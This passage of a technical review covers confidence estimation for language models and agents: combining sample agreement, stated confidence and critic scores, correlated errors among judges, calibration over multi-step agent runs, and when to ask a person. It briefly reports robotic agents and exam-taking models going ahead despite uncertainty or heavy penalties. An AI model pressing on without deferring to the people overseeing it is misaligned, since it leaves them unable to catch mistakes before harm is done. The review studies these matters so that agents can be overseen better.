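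Two samples can only match or differ, so many right and wrong answers tie on agreement. These ties limit the AUROC of agreement alone, but it can still separate answers with similar stated confidence. Almost any weighting of agreement and stated confidence gave nearly the same AUROC.

Studies differ on whether agreement or stated confidence is the better signal alone. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that agreement had about twice the resolution of stated confidence but took about ten times the compute. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found the opposite on 100 TriviaQA questions. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for one model and 0.937 for another, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three extra samples. A fixed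 mix of the two signals brought no reliable gain, but the models made only nine and eight errors, so the test could easily have missed a moderate one.

Ding also compared signals on 50 GPQA questions with GPT-4.1 mini. Averaging the signals' ranks gave the lowest calibration error, 0.13, but stated confidence alone gave the best risk-coverage curve. The margins of error were wide, and the differences fell within them.

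### Fixed weights and penalties

The simplest way to combine signals is to choose the weights by hand. *UQLM* (2025) describes a software package that computes a weighted average with default, user-chosen or tuned weights. Its default combination follows Chen and Mueller (2024) and combines the model's judgement of its own answer with two measures of agreement. Hand-set weights can rank answers well, as in Del and colleagues' tests, but an agent can't tell from a ranking alone whether an answer's chance of being right exceeds 0.75.

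The insurance tutorial from the first section, by Hingane, subtracts a penalty instead:

confidence = max(0, agreement − 0.5 × severity)

Severity starts at zero. The critic adds 0.6 if the agent would approve a claim above $10,000, and 0.3 if the votes differ. The table applies these rules and the tutorial's cut-off of 0.7 to five votes.

| Votes to approve | Claim | Severity | Confidence | Result |
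|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | Small | 0 | 1.00 | Approve |
| 5 of 5 | Large | 0.6 | 0.70 | Approve |
| 4 of 5 | Small | 0.3 | 0.65 | Person |
| 4 of 5 | Large | 0.9 | 0.35 | Person |

The unanimous large claim passes because the rule stops only scores below 0.7. With five votes, or the tutorial's default of three, the whole calculation makes the same decisions as the much simpler rule of approving a claim only when every vote is for approval. The critic's penalty for large claims never changes the result, but its penalty for disagreement does, because the small claim with one dissenting vote would otherwise pass with a score of 0.8. The formula counts disagreement twice, since one dissenting vote in five lowers the confidence by 0.2 through the agreement and another 0.15 through the critic.

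These scores are not probabilities. A score of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70 out of 100 such decisions are correct, and the agent can still be wrong when the score is 1.00. The weight of 0.5 is also arbitrary. Raising it to 0.6 would send the unanimous large claim to a person, and lowering it to 0.3 would approve the small claim with one dissenting vote. To tell whether either change is an improvement, the developer needs to know how often approvals of such claims were mistakes.

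### Fitting the weights to outcomes

Logistic regression chooses the weights from labelled questions. With agreement and a critic's score as inputs, it computes the probability p that the leading answer is right from

logit(p) = b₀ + b₁ × logit(agreement) + b₂ × logit(critic's score)

where logit(x) = log(x/(1 − x)), the logarithm of the odds. The program picks the three b values that make the recorded outcomes most probable. If the critic's score adds little to the agreement, b₂ will be close to zero. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) describes a related method that tunes the weights of an average on graded answers, either alone or together with the decision threshold.

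Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, compared logistic regression, a tuned average and two decision-tree methods for combining signals. They used two Gemini 2.5 models and two GPT-4o models on nine datasets, with ten samples per prompt. The best combination had a higher AUROC than the best single signal in 30 of 32 cases, and its calibration error never exceeded 0.06. Some gains appeared with only 100 labelled answers, and logistic regression usually stopped improving at 200 to 300.

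The next table averages their results over the 20 combinations of model and short-answer dataset.

| Signals available | AUROC, best single signal | AUROC, best combination |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities from one answer | 0.722 | 0.729 |
| Text only, including extra samples | 0.758 | 0.787 |
| All signals | 0.788 | 0.819 |

Combining signals added about three points when the combination included extra samples, and less than one point when every signal came from the token probabilities of a single answer. Those token-probability measures overlap heavily. In these averages, the text-only combinations are three points worse than the full ones and no better than the best single signal from the full set, although Chauhan and colleagues describe them as nearly as effective as the full ones.

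The fitted weights also worked fairly well on new datasets. When Chauhan and colleagues trained a combination on one dataset and applied it to another from the same domain, AUROC fell by at most 0.03. They did not test transfer between domains, such as from mathematics to factual questions, or between models. An agent with a fixed threshold also needs the calibration to carry over, which a stable AUROC doesn't guarantee.

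### Weighting agreement by confidence

A program can also combine the signals while it counts the votes. In confidence-weighted agreement, each sample i has a confidence c(i), and the share of answer *a* is

share(a) = Σ exp(c(i)/T) over samples that give *a* / Σ exp(c(j)/T) over all samples

A large T makes all the weights nearly equal, as in a plain vote, while a very small T gives almost all the weight to the most confident sample. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) tuned T on a tenth of the questions and tested nine models on four datasets. With P(True) as the confidence measure, a weighted vote over ten samples was as accurate, on average, as an unweighted vote over 18.6. In a later comparison, Althoubi found no reliable gain in accuracy from such weights.

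The weighted share can overstate confidence. If all ten samples give the same answer, that answer's share is 1 even when the model gives each sample a confidence of only 0.3. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another way to pool stated confidence, which gives more weight to samples that match the majority. When deciding whether to answer, it seems safer to pass agreement and average confidence to the regression as separate inputs, so that low confidence can still count against a unanimous answer.

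### Finishing the ten-sample example

In the example from the first section, six of ten samples give answer A, the critic scores A at 0.7, and the model is right on half of such questions. A wrong answer carries a penalty of 3, so the agent needs a probability above 0.75. We now assume both signals are calibrated, meaning that 60% of leading answers with this level of agreement are right, as are 70% of leading answers with this critic score.

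Suppose the signals are also independent given correctness. Among right answers, knowing the agreement then tells us nothing about the critic's score, and the same is true among wrong answers. Bayes' rule then gives

odds = odds from agreement × odds from critic / base odds

The odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 from the agreement and 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 from the critic. Since the base odds are 1, the combined odds are the product of these two, 3.5, which gives a probability of 3.5/4.5, or 0.78. The expected value of answering is 0.78 − 3 × 0.22, or about 0.11, whereas it would be negative with either signal alone.

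The result depends on the base rate. If the model were right on 70% of such questions, the critic's 0.7 would add no information, the agreement of 0.6 would count against the answer, and the same formula would give 0.6.

The critic may instead repeat the sampler's bias, for example because both calls go to one model that has learned a misconception. The probability stays at 0.7 if the agreement adds nothing to the critic's score, or at 0.6 if the critic's score adds nothing to the agreement. It can also be lower than both figures when the two signals are misleading on the same questions. The agent should abstain in all of these cases.

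### Using held-out data to measure the overlap

Suppose the developers check the leading answers to 200 labelled questions and find that 100 are right and 100 are wrong. They classify each signal as high or low. Agreement is high for 60 of the right answers and 40 of the wrong ones, so 60% of answers with high agreement are right. The critic's score is high for 70 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones, so 70% of answers with a high score are right.

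If the signals are independent given correctness, both should be high for 42 of the 70 right answers (60%) and 12 of the 30 wrong ones (40%). The table compares these counts with two cases in which the signals fail together more often.

| Case | Right, both high | Wrong, both high | Accuracy | Average payoff of answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 42 | 12 | 78% | 0.11 |
| Some shared errors | 42 | 18 | 70% | −0.20 |
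| Every high critic score on a wrong answer coincides with high agreement | 42 | 30 | 58% | −0.67 |

The separate figures of 60% and 70% are the same in every row, so the developers can't tell which case holds by checking the calibration of each signal on its own. They have to look at the answers for which both signals are high. In this example, only two more shared errors (14 instead of 12) would lower accuracy to exactly 75% and remove the advantage of answering.

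A small labelled set can't measure this precisely. With 54 answers in the group, an observed accuracy of 78% has a margin of error of about 11 points. The developers would need about 110 answers in the group, or 400 labelled questions in total, to reduce the margin to 8 points and separate 78% from 70%. They would need about 860 answers in the group to show that 78% exceeds the 75% threshold. Until they have that many, they might reasonably have the agent abstain on cases this close to the threshold.

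Logistic regression accounts for the overlap through its weights. When calibrated signals are independent and the base rate is 0.5, the ideal weights are b₀ = 0 and b₁ = b₂ = 1, which reproduce the 0.78. If fitting the model to the labelled questions instead gives b₁ = 0.3 and b₂ = 0.8, the same signals give 0.69, and the agent abstains.

### How often judges make the same mistakes

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this kind of overlap between models that judge which of two responses is better. Ten judges, built from five small open models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation ρ of 0.21. With that correlation, n judges provide as much statistical evidence as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, which is about 3.5 for these ten. This figure does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

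GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By the same formula, the three provided as much evidence as about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, little better than one of them alone.

Frontier judges from different companies were about as correlated in this study as judges from the same company, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports higher correlation for models from the same developer. Both studies found more shared errors among more accurate models, so the overlap still needs to be measured when the critic comes from another company.

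The overlap can be greatest on confident errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined the 84 most confident errors made by Jev, the decision model from the earlier medical tests, across seven sets of graded texts. Language-model judges repeated Jev's wrong grade in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96.0%. The expected share was 50.3%, given how often each judge gave that wrong grade on other texts with the same criterion and correct grade. Human graders had disagreed about many of these texts, so some of the errors may reflect doubtful labels.

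An agent's developers can make the same comparison. In the example, the critic gives a high score to 30% of all wrong answers. If it gives a high score to 45% of the wrong answers with high agreement (18 of 40), it shares some of the sampler's errors.

Signals can share errors even when their overall correlation is low. Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels on pairs where judges that tend to favour one position had chosen the worse response. As the share of reversed labels rose to 20%, the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, even though the majority was wrong more often. They also tried rules that discount votes from judges with shared errors, but none consistently beat a plain majority. Counting the errors where the signals agree is therefore more useful than a single correlation.

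### The complete procedure

The pseudocode below includes the option of asking a person, who is right with probability q and costs c per question. It keeps each signal between 0.01 and 0.99 because the logit of 0 or 1 is infinite.

```
SIGNALS(question):
    draw N samples, each with an answer and a stated confidence
    group the samples whose answers match
    leader     = answer of the largest group, breaking ties at random
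    agreement  = size of the largest group / N
    confidence = mean stated confidence in the largest group
    critic     = critic's score for leader
    limit all three signals to the range 0.01 to 0.99
    return leader, agreement, confidence, critic

FIT(labelled questions):
    set aside some of the questions for testing
    for each remaining question:
        run SIGNALS and record whether leader is right
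    fit logit(p) = b0 + b1*logit(agreement)
                      + b2*logit(confidence) + b3*logit(critic)
    on the test questions, compare p with accuracy,
        especially near the threshold and where all signals are high
    if they differ, collect more labels and refit

DECIDE(question):
    run SIGNALS and compute p from the fitted formula
    value of answering  = p - λ*(1 - p)
    value of asking     = q - λ*(1 - q) - c
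    value of abstaining = 0
    take the option with the highest value
```

If a person is available, asking becomes the best choice in the ten-sample example. With q = 0.95 and c = 0.3, asking is worth 0.5 on average, which is more than the 0.11 from answering even if the signals are independent.

The procedure makes N + 1 model calls per question when a simple program can match the answers. This example assumes a 500-token question and 2,000-token responses, each including the reasoning and the stated confidence. The critic reads the question, one response and 100 tokens of instructions, then writes 500 tokens. The last column repeats the AUROC figures from Del and colleagues for mathematics, other technical subjects and the humanities.

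| Version | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample, stated confidence | 1 | 500 | 2,000 | 0.713, 0.738, 0.685 |
| Two samples, both signals | 2 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.842, 0.802, 0.749 |
| Five samples, both signals | 5 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 0.868, 0.815, 0.764 |
| Eight samples, both signals | 8 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 0.884, 0.820, 0.770 |
| Ten samples, both signals and a critic | 11 | 7,600 | 20,500 | Not tested |

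Open-ended answers cost more because the program may need further calls to decide which ones have the same meaning.

### What to drop under a tight budget

The full procedure has no revision step. A developer on a tight budget should not add one unless it brings in outside information, because revision without such information often lowered accuracy. The next way to save is to draw five samples instead of eight. The three extra calls raised AUROC by only 1.6 points in mathematics and about half a point in the other domains.

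A separate critic call to the same model is also hard to justify as a default. Del and colleagues had their models score a finished chain of reasoning in a second pass. The best version had an AUROC of 0.738 in mathematics, about the same as the 0.732 from asking for a confidence figure with the answer. Two samples with both signals did much better, at 0.842.

Having a model check its own answer can still help on some tasks. Phalod (2026, *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*) compared P(True) with the probabilities the model had already assigned to the answer options. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the check raised Qwen-7B's AUROC from 0.555 to 0.886. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, it rose only from 0.593 to 0.667, and for TinyLlama-1.1B it fell from 0.562 to 0.363. The check adds little computation if the program continues from the finished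 response; Taubenfeld and colleagues needed about 20 extra input tokens and one output token. A critic with its own documents can contribute information that none of the samples contain, so the developer should test it before removing it.

Cutting from five samples to two lowers AUROC by a further 2.6 points in mathematics and about 1.4 elsewhere. It also removes the benefit of voting, because two samples that disagree have no majority. In Del and colleagues' tests, accuracy was 1.5 to 2.0 points lower with two samples than with five.

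A developer who has to drop signals should drop the second sample last. Compared with a single sample and its stated confidence, it raised AUROC by 12.9 points in mathematics and 6.4 in the other two domains. Stated confidence adds only a few tokens when the model is already writing an answer, so there is little reason to drop it. However, Meyer and colleagues found that changing the request to an equivalent wording moved 4% to 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8, so the developer should keep the wording fixed after fitting the weights.

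A smaller procedure also takes fewer calls to collect the labelled data. For 200 labelled questions, the full version takes 2,200 calls, while drawing two samples per question takes 400.

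## Agents that act over many steps

The procedure in the previous section returns one answer to one question, but an agent that changes a customer's flight has to ask for the booking number, look it up, search for other flights, confirm a choice and update the booking. The agent's actions and what it observes after each one form a trajectory. Developers want to estimate the whole task's chance of success early enough to step in.

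### Why the earlier signals work less well

Errors carry forward from one step to the next. If an agent misreads a booking number, it retrieves the wrong booking and treats that booking as the right one in every later step. Small error rates compound even when steps fail independently. An agent that succeeds at each step with probability 0.99 completes 90% of 10-step tasks, 61% of 50-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks.

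Tools and users add uncertainty from outside the model. A search may return an outdated page, and a customer may forget to mention a second passenger. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent's own token probabilities show how predictable a user's messages are. Another model played the user, and the agent's probabilities for the messages differed markedly from those of the model that wrote them. A separate model instructed to predict the next message came closer in many cases.

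Measuring agreement also takes a lot of computation. Ten runs of a 50-step task take 500 steps, and in a live system some of those steps would book flights or send messages. A developer can instead sample the next action ten times and carry out only one. This avoids the unwanted side effects but still takes ten model calls per step.

The program then has to determine which of the sampled actions match. Differently worded database queries may return the same rows, and identical queries may return different rows if the data has changed. Lin and colleagues point out that the implication tests used for semantic entropy compare the meanings of sentences and don't determine whether two actions have the same effect. Disagreement can also be harmless, as it was with the prime numbers. For example, an agent could start by asking for either the customer's name or the booking number.

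Data with labels for each turn is also scarce. Oh and colleagues surveyed 44 agent benchmarks and found that only four label every turn as right or wrong. Another ten check intermediate milestones, and the remaining 30 record only the final outcome.

### Why calibrated steps don't give a calibrated task

Lin and colleagues use a coin flip to show that multiplying the confidence figures for a task's steps can give the wrong chance of success for the task, even when every figure is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a task has two steps, and both succeed if a single fair coin lands heads and fail if it lands tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 1/2 is calibrated for both. The product is 1/4, but the task succeeds with probability 1/2. If the first step instead succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the confidence figures and their product stay the same, but the task never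 succeeds.

The missing information is the correlation ρ between the two outcomes. If the steps succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, then

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

In the coin example the square roots multiply to 1/4, so the result is 1/2 when ρ is 1 and 0 when ρ is −1.

The gap can be much larger in a long task. If each of 20 steps succeeds 95% of the time, the product of their success rates is 0.36. But suppose the agent misunderstands 5% of requests, gets every step wrong on those, and makes no other mistakes. Then each step and the whole task both succeed 95% of the time.

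Overconfidence instead raises the product. If the agent states 0.97 for steps that succeed 95% of the time, the product over 20 steps rises from 0.36 to 0.54. Lin and colleagues measured both effects. On short chains of questions, overconfidence had the larger effect and the product was too high. They also tested two models on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as cleaning an apple and putting it in the fridge. There, success at one step was positively correlated with success at earlier steps, and multiplying the steps' average success rates underestimated the chance of success over more than a few steps.

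The correct calculation multiplies together each step's chance of success, given that all the earlier steps succeeded. In the example of the misunderstood requests, that chance is 0.95 for the first step and 1 for each of the other 19. To estimate it for a given step, a developer needs runs with no earlier mistakes, and these become rarer as runs get longer. If 5% of the remaining runs fail at each step, about 360 of 1,000 runs are left after 20 steps and about 77 after 50.

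This calculation also assumes that one failed step ruins the task. But many agents retry a failed call or change their plan, so it may be better to predict the final outcome directly from what has happened so far.

### Three signals on customer-service tasks

Oh and colleagues tested existing signals on τ²-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and uses software tools to solve the customer's problem. The Retail tasks involve orders, returns and addresses, and the Telecom tasks involve faults with phones and mobile data. Each set has 114 tasks, and each agent tried every task once at a temperature of zero.

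The first two signals were the average log-probability and average entropy of the agent's tokens over the whole run. The third was the average of the agent's own estimates, stated at every turn, of how likely its current action was to be correct. The table shows how well each signal separated successful runs from failed ones, measured by AUROC.

| Model and tasks | Tasks solved | Log-probability | Token entropy | Stated confidence |
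|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Retail | 50.9% | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, Telecom | 51.7% | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, Retail | 44.7% | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, Telecom | 96.5% | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

With 114 tasks split about evenly between success and failure, a useless signal would score between roughly 0.39 and 0.61 in 95% of tests. Only GPT-4.1's Telecom results are outside this range, and among them only stated confidence is well above it. The last row is very weak evidence because Kimi-K2.5 failed only about four of the Telecom tasks.

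Averaging may be part of the problem, because a run can contain dozens of routine turns and one decisive mistake that hardly changes the mean. The answer token in a long chain of reasoning had a similarly small effect.

This test did not include repeated sampling, which Oh and colleagues think takes too much computation for long tasks. The results therefore do not show whether agreement on individual actions would have predicted failure better.

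They also plotted average uncertainty during the runs. Successful and failed runs overlapped heavily throughout. In some Telecom tests, uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of the failed runs, so an agent can evidently become more certain as it goes wrong.

Oh and colleagues suggest that a better measure should fall when the agent learns something useful. They write the total uncertainty of a run as the uncertainty of the user's request plus the uncertainty of each action and the response to it. When a question or lookup draws on established facts, they propose subtracting the information it yields about the request. Other actions would still add uncertainty. The proposal is only a sketch, and the information gained from a customer's reply is hard to measure.

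### Confidence during runs of up to 50 steps

Lin and colleagues asked the stricter question of whether the chance of success estimated partway through a run is calibrated at that point. They tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps. Stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

The step-count baseline uses only the number of steps the agent has taken. It probably does well because easy tasks finish early, so a run that is still going at step 40 is more likely to fail. Before relying on a confidence signal, a developer should therefore check that adding it to the step count improves predictions of failure.

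Pooling all the steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs. The table uses invented figures to show how this can happen with an agent that always states a 70% chance of success.

| Point in the run | Estimates | Stated confidence | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 300 | 70% | 80% |
| Late | 100 | 70% | 40% |
| All together | 400 | 70% | 70% |

The pooled calibration error is zero, but the agent is overconfident by 30 points when it is most likely to fail. Lin and colleagues propose TC-ECE (Trajectory-Checkpoint Expected Calibration Error), which measures calibration separately at each checkpoint in a run. They also recommend reporting how many runs reached each checkpoint, because the samples at late checkpoints are small and include only the runs that lasted that long.

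### Combining signals from different steps

Several methods replace the simple product with a measure that accounts for the links between steps. SAUP (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adds up the uncertainty of the steps using learned weights, so that critical steps count more than routine ones. UProp (Duan and colleagues, 2025) samples alternative decisions at each step and measures how much the choice of action depends on things the model doesn't know. It then adds up these amounts over the run and shows where most of the uncertainty entered.

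Donaldson and colleagues (2026) use a probabilistic network to model how errors pass between the stages of an agent that answers questions from retrieved documents. The network uses warning signs, such as disagreement among samples, to estimate the chance that the run has failed and which stage most likely caused the failure. If the search is the likely cause, an agent could repeat it without redoing the whole task.

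Holistic Trajectory Calibration extracts features that describe a whole finished run and uses a simple model to turn them into one calibrated confidence score. Its developers evaluated it on eight benchmarks. Because it needs the whole run, it is better suited to deciding whether to accept completed work than to deciding whether to stop a run in progress.

Tran-Truong and Le (2026) describe an agent as moving between a few states, with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next. In a simplified example, an agent is either on track or off track. At each step, an agent on track finishes the task with probability 0.2, goes off track with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays as it is. An agent off track recovers with probability 0.1, fails for good with probability 0.2 and otherwise stays as it is. If r₁ and r₂ are the chances of eventual success from the two states, then

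r₁ = 0.2 + 0.7r₁ + 0.1r₂

r₂ = 0.1r₁ + 0.7r₂

The solution is r₁ = 0.75 and r₂ = 0.25. If the developers double the chance of recovery to 0.2 and reduce the chance of permanent failure to 0.1, r₁ rises to 0.86 and r₂ to 0.57. Unlike the product of step confidences, this calculation allows for recovery. It treats all agents that are "off track" alike, so its accuracy depends on whether the chosen states capture the differences that matter.

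Lin and colleagues compare these methods by the signals they use and what they return, but that is not enough to determine which method predicts failure best. Most of the methods also do not specify what the agent should do with the estimate.

### Reflecting when confidence is low

In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) present AUQ, a method that needs no training and uses stated confidence to change what the agent does during a run.

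1. At each step, the agent proposes an action, states its confidence from 0 to 1 and explains any doubts.
2. If the confidence is at or above a threshold, typically 0.8 to 0.95, the agent carries out the action.
3. If it is lower, the program discards the proposal and starts three parallel attempts at a better one. The prompt tells the model to address the doubts it has just described, and each attempt can go through up to three rounds of revision.
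4. The program takes a confidence-weighted vote among the three attempts and picks the winning action.
5. The agent's memory keeps the chosen action together with its confidence and explanation, so later steps can take earlier doubts into account.

In the household and shopping tests, the program counted actions as votes for the same choice if their text matched after minor clean-up. The wording of research plans varies more, so the program could use a model to judge whether two plans followed the same strategy.

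To save computation, some agents keep only their last few steps in context. If such an agent is still uncertain after reflecting, AUQ gives it the full history and lets it reflect again.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 140 ALFWorld tasks and 140 tasks from WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find a product that meets a customer's requirements. ReAct, the basic agent, alternates between reasoning and acting. The "check every step" agent reviews each proposed action, and the voting agent takes the majority choice among six samples at each step. The Reflexion agent could learn from two failed attempts at the same task before its score counted. For the calibration error, the agent's confidence in the whole task is the lowest confidence in the run.

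| Method | ALFWorld success | WebShop success | ALFWorld calibration error | WebShop calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 63.6% | 29.3% | 0.255 | 0.329 |
| Reflexion | 67.9% | 30.7% | 0.199 | 0.272 |
| Check every step | 66.4% | 33.4% | 0.185 | 0.298 |
| Vote at every step | 69.5% | 37.1% | 0.178 | 0.242 |
| AUQ, memory only | 65.7% | 31.4% | 0.104 | 0.138 |
| AUQ, reflection only | 72.9% | 38.6% | 0.131 | 0.262 |
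| AUQ, both | 74.3% | 42.9% | 0.093 | 0.210 |

Reflection accounts for most of the gain in success. Alone, it added 9.3 points on both benchmarks, while storing confidence in memory added 2.1. Memory improved calibration more than reflection did, especially on WebShop.

AUQ's advantage over voting is less certain than its improvement over ReAct. It solved about seven more ALFWorld tasks and eight more WebShop tasks than voting did, but with 140 tasks each, success rates have a margin of error of about eight points. Zhang and colleagues write that AUQ corrects 14.3% of ReAct's failures and spoils 3.6% of its successes. These figures match the 10.7-point gain on ALFWorld only if they are shares of all 140 tasks. In that case, AUQ would have fixed 20 of ReAct's failures (39%) and spoiled five of its successes, keeping the other 94%.

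This result is better than those of most earlier tests of revision without outside information, probably in part because the agent reconsiders only doubtful actions. It also has some evidence from how the environment responded to its earlier actions. The extra samples may matter too, because AUQ makes several attempts at each doubtful step while the "check every step" agent makes one.

Stated confidence separated successful runs from failed ones much better on ALFWorld than on τ²-bench. For ReAct, the average confidence over a run had an AUROC of 0.783, and the confidence at the last step had an AUROC of 0.913. But by the last step, an agent can often see whether it has completed its task, such as cleaning an apple and putting it in the fridge, and it is too late to prevent a failure. The lowest confidence in the run, which is closer to an early warning, had an AUROC of 0.667 for ReAct and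 0.791 for AUQ.

Reflection can also make an agent more confident in a plan that doesn't work. It often raised confidence more in the failed runs than in the successful ones. A high confidence score after reflection is therefore weaker evidence of success than the same score without it, and a developer who fits confidence to outcomes should treat the two separately.

The method helped less with open-ended work. On DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks that each end in a written report, adding AUQ to an existing agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the overall score from 50.62 to 51.97. A threshold of about 0.9 gave the best balance between success and the number of model calls. At 0.95, the agent made many more calls for little extra success. Zhang and colleagues warn that models with fewer than 7 billion parameters are worse at expressing their uncertainty, so the method may not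 suit them.

### Whether stepping in now would help

AUQ makes the agent reflect whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, whatever it is about to do. Such a threshold can be the best rule for a single answer. But over many steps, the same risk can call for different responses, because some mistakes are easy to undo and others are permanent.

Lin and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the intervention advantage, a quantity they take from earlier work. For an intervention such as asking a person, at a given point in the run, it is

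advantage = expected payoff if the agent intervenes now − expected payoff if it continues

Suppose there is a 30% chance that an agent has picked the wrong item. The agent gains 1 point for completing the task and loses 0.3 points for asking a person, who always gives the right answer. If it opens the wrong file, it notices, loses 0.1 points and opens another one. If it emails a confidential document to the wrong person, it loses 3 points and the task ends.

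| Situation | Continue | Ask a person | Advantage of asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About to open a file | 0.97 | 0.70 | −0.27 | Continue |
| About to send the email | −0.20 | 0.70 | 0.90 | Ask |
| Email already sent | −0.20 | −0.50 | −0.30 | Continue |

The chance of a mistake is 30% in every row, so a threshold on risk would treat all three situations alike. Yet asking a person is worthwhile only immediately before the email goes out. In the last row, the expected loss is as large as in the row above, but a person can no longer prevent it.

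A developer could estimate the advantage of an intervention by running an agent many times from the same point in a test environment, with and without the intervention, and comparing the average rewards. This requires an environment that the developer can reset, and researchers have not settled on standard estimators or benchmarks. A simpler option is to sort actions by how hard they are to reverse and require approval for the permanent ones, however confident the agent is.

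When a request is ambiguous, a search won't help and the agent should ask the user. In Deng and colleagues (2026), the agent asks the question expected to remove the most uncertainty about what the user wants. Suppose a customer with two bookings asks to cancel "my flight". Asking which one removes one bit of uncertainty about the request. The agent may be even less sure which of four meals the customer would like, but knowing that wouldn't help it cancel the right flight.

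KnowNo (Ren and colleagues, 2023) uses a conformal method to decide when a robot should ask for help. It builds a set of plausible next actions that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The robot acts if the set has one action and asks for help if it has several. The guarantee covers one decision at a time, so without further assumptions the permitted error rates add up over the steps of a task. If each set may miss the right action 1% of the time, the chance of at least one miss in 50 steps could be as high as 50%.

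Even a good estimate helps only if the agent acts on it. Yeke and colleagues (2026) found that robotic agents tended to go ahead despite uncertainty about what they saw or what was physically possible. The models that kept answering exam questions under heavy penalties behaved similarly. This is another reason to put the rule in a program outside the model.

### Agreement among several agents

Some systems divide a task among several agents or have them debate an answer, and then treat agreement as a sign of reliability. Suppose five agents answer a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely beforehand, and each agent is right 80% of the time. If they judge independently, each vote multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 4. A four-to-one vote then gives odds of 4⁴/4 = 64 to 1, or a 98.5% chance that the majority is right.

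Suppose instead that one agent answered first, and three others read its message and repeated it. The vote is still four to one, but only two agents have judged independently, one on each side. The odds that the majority is right are now 4/4 = 1, a 50% chance. Errors shared between separate models, such as those in the earlier tests of judges, have a similar effect, and communication between agents can add to it.

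Huang and colleagues (2026) estimate how many independent votes a consensus amounts to once copying is discounted. They reconstruct which agents read which messages, test whether an agent would have voted differently without those messages, and give less weight to votes that change. Other methods, such as DebUnc (Yoffe and colleagues, 2025), attach the sender's uncertainty to each message so that the receiver can discount doubtful claims. This works only if the stated uncertainty is informative, and it may make a confident wrong message more persuasive.

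Morandi (2026) uses a sequential test to decide when a debate should end. After each round, the test updates the odds that the current consensus is right. With permitted error rates of 5%, it accepts the consensus when the evidence reaches 19 to 1 in favour, and passes the question on or abstains when it reaches 19 to 1 against. Starting from even odds, if each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by 4, three pieces would be enough to stop. Lin and colleagues caution that agents respond to each other, so a developer can't treat successive rounds as independent evidence. If the third agent only repeats the second, the true odds are still 16 to 1 and the debate should continue.
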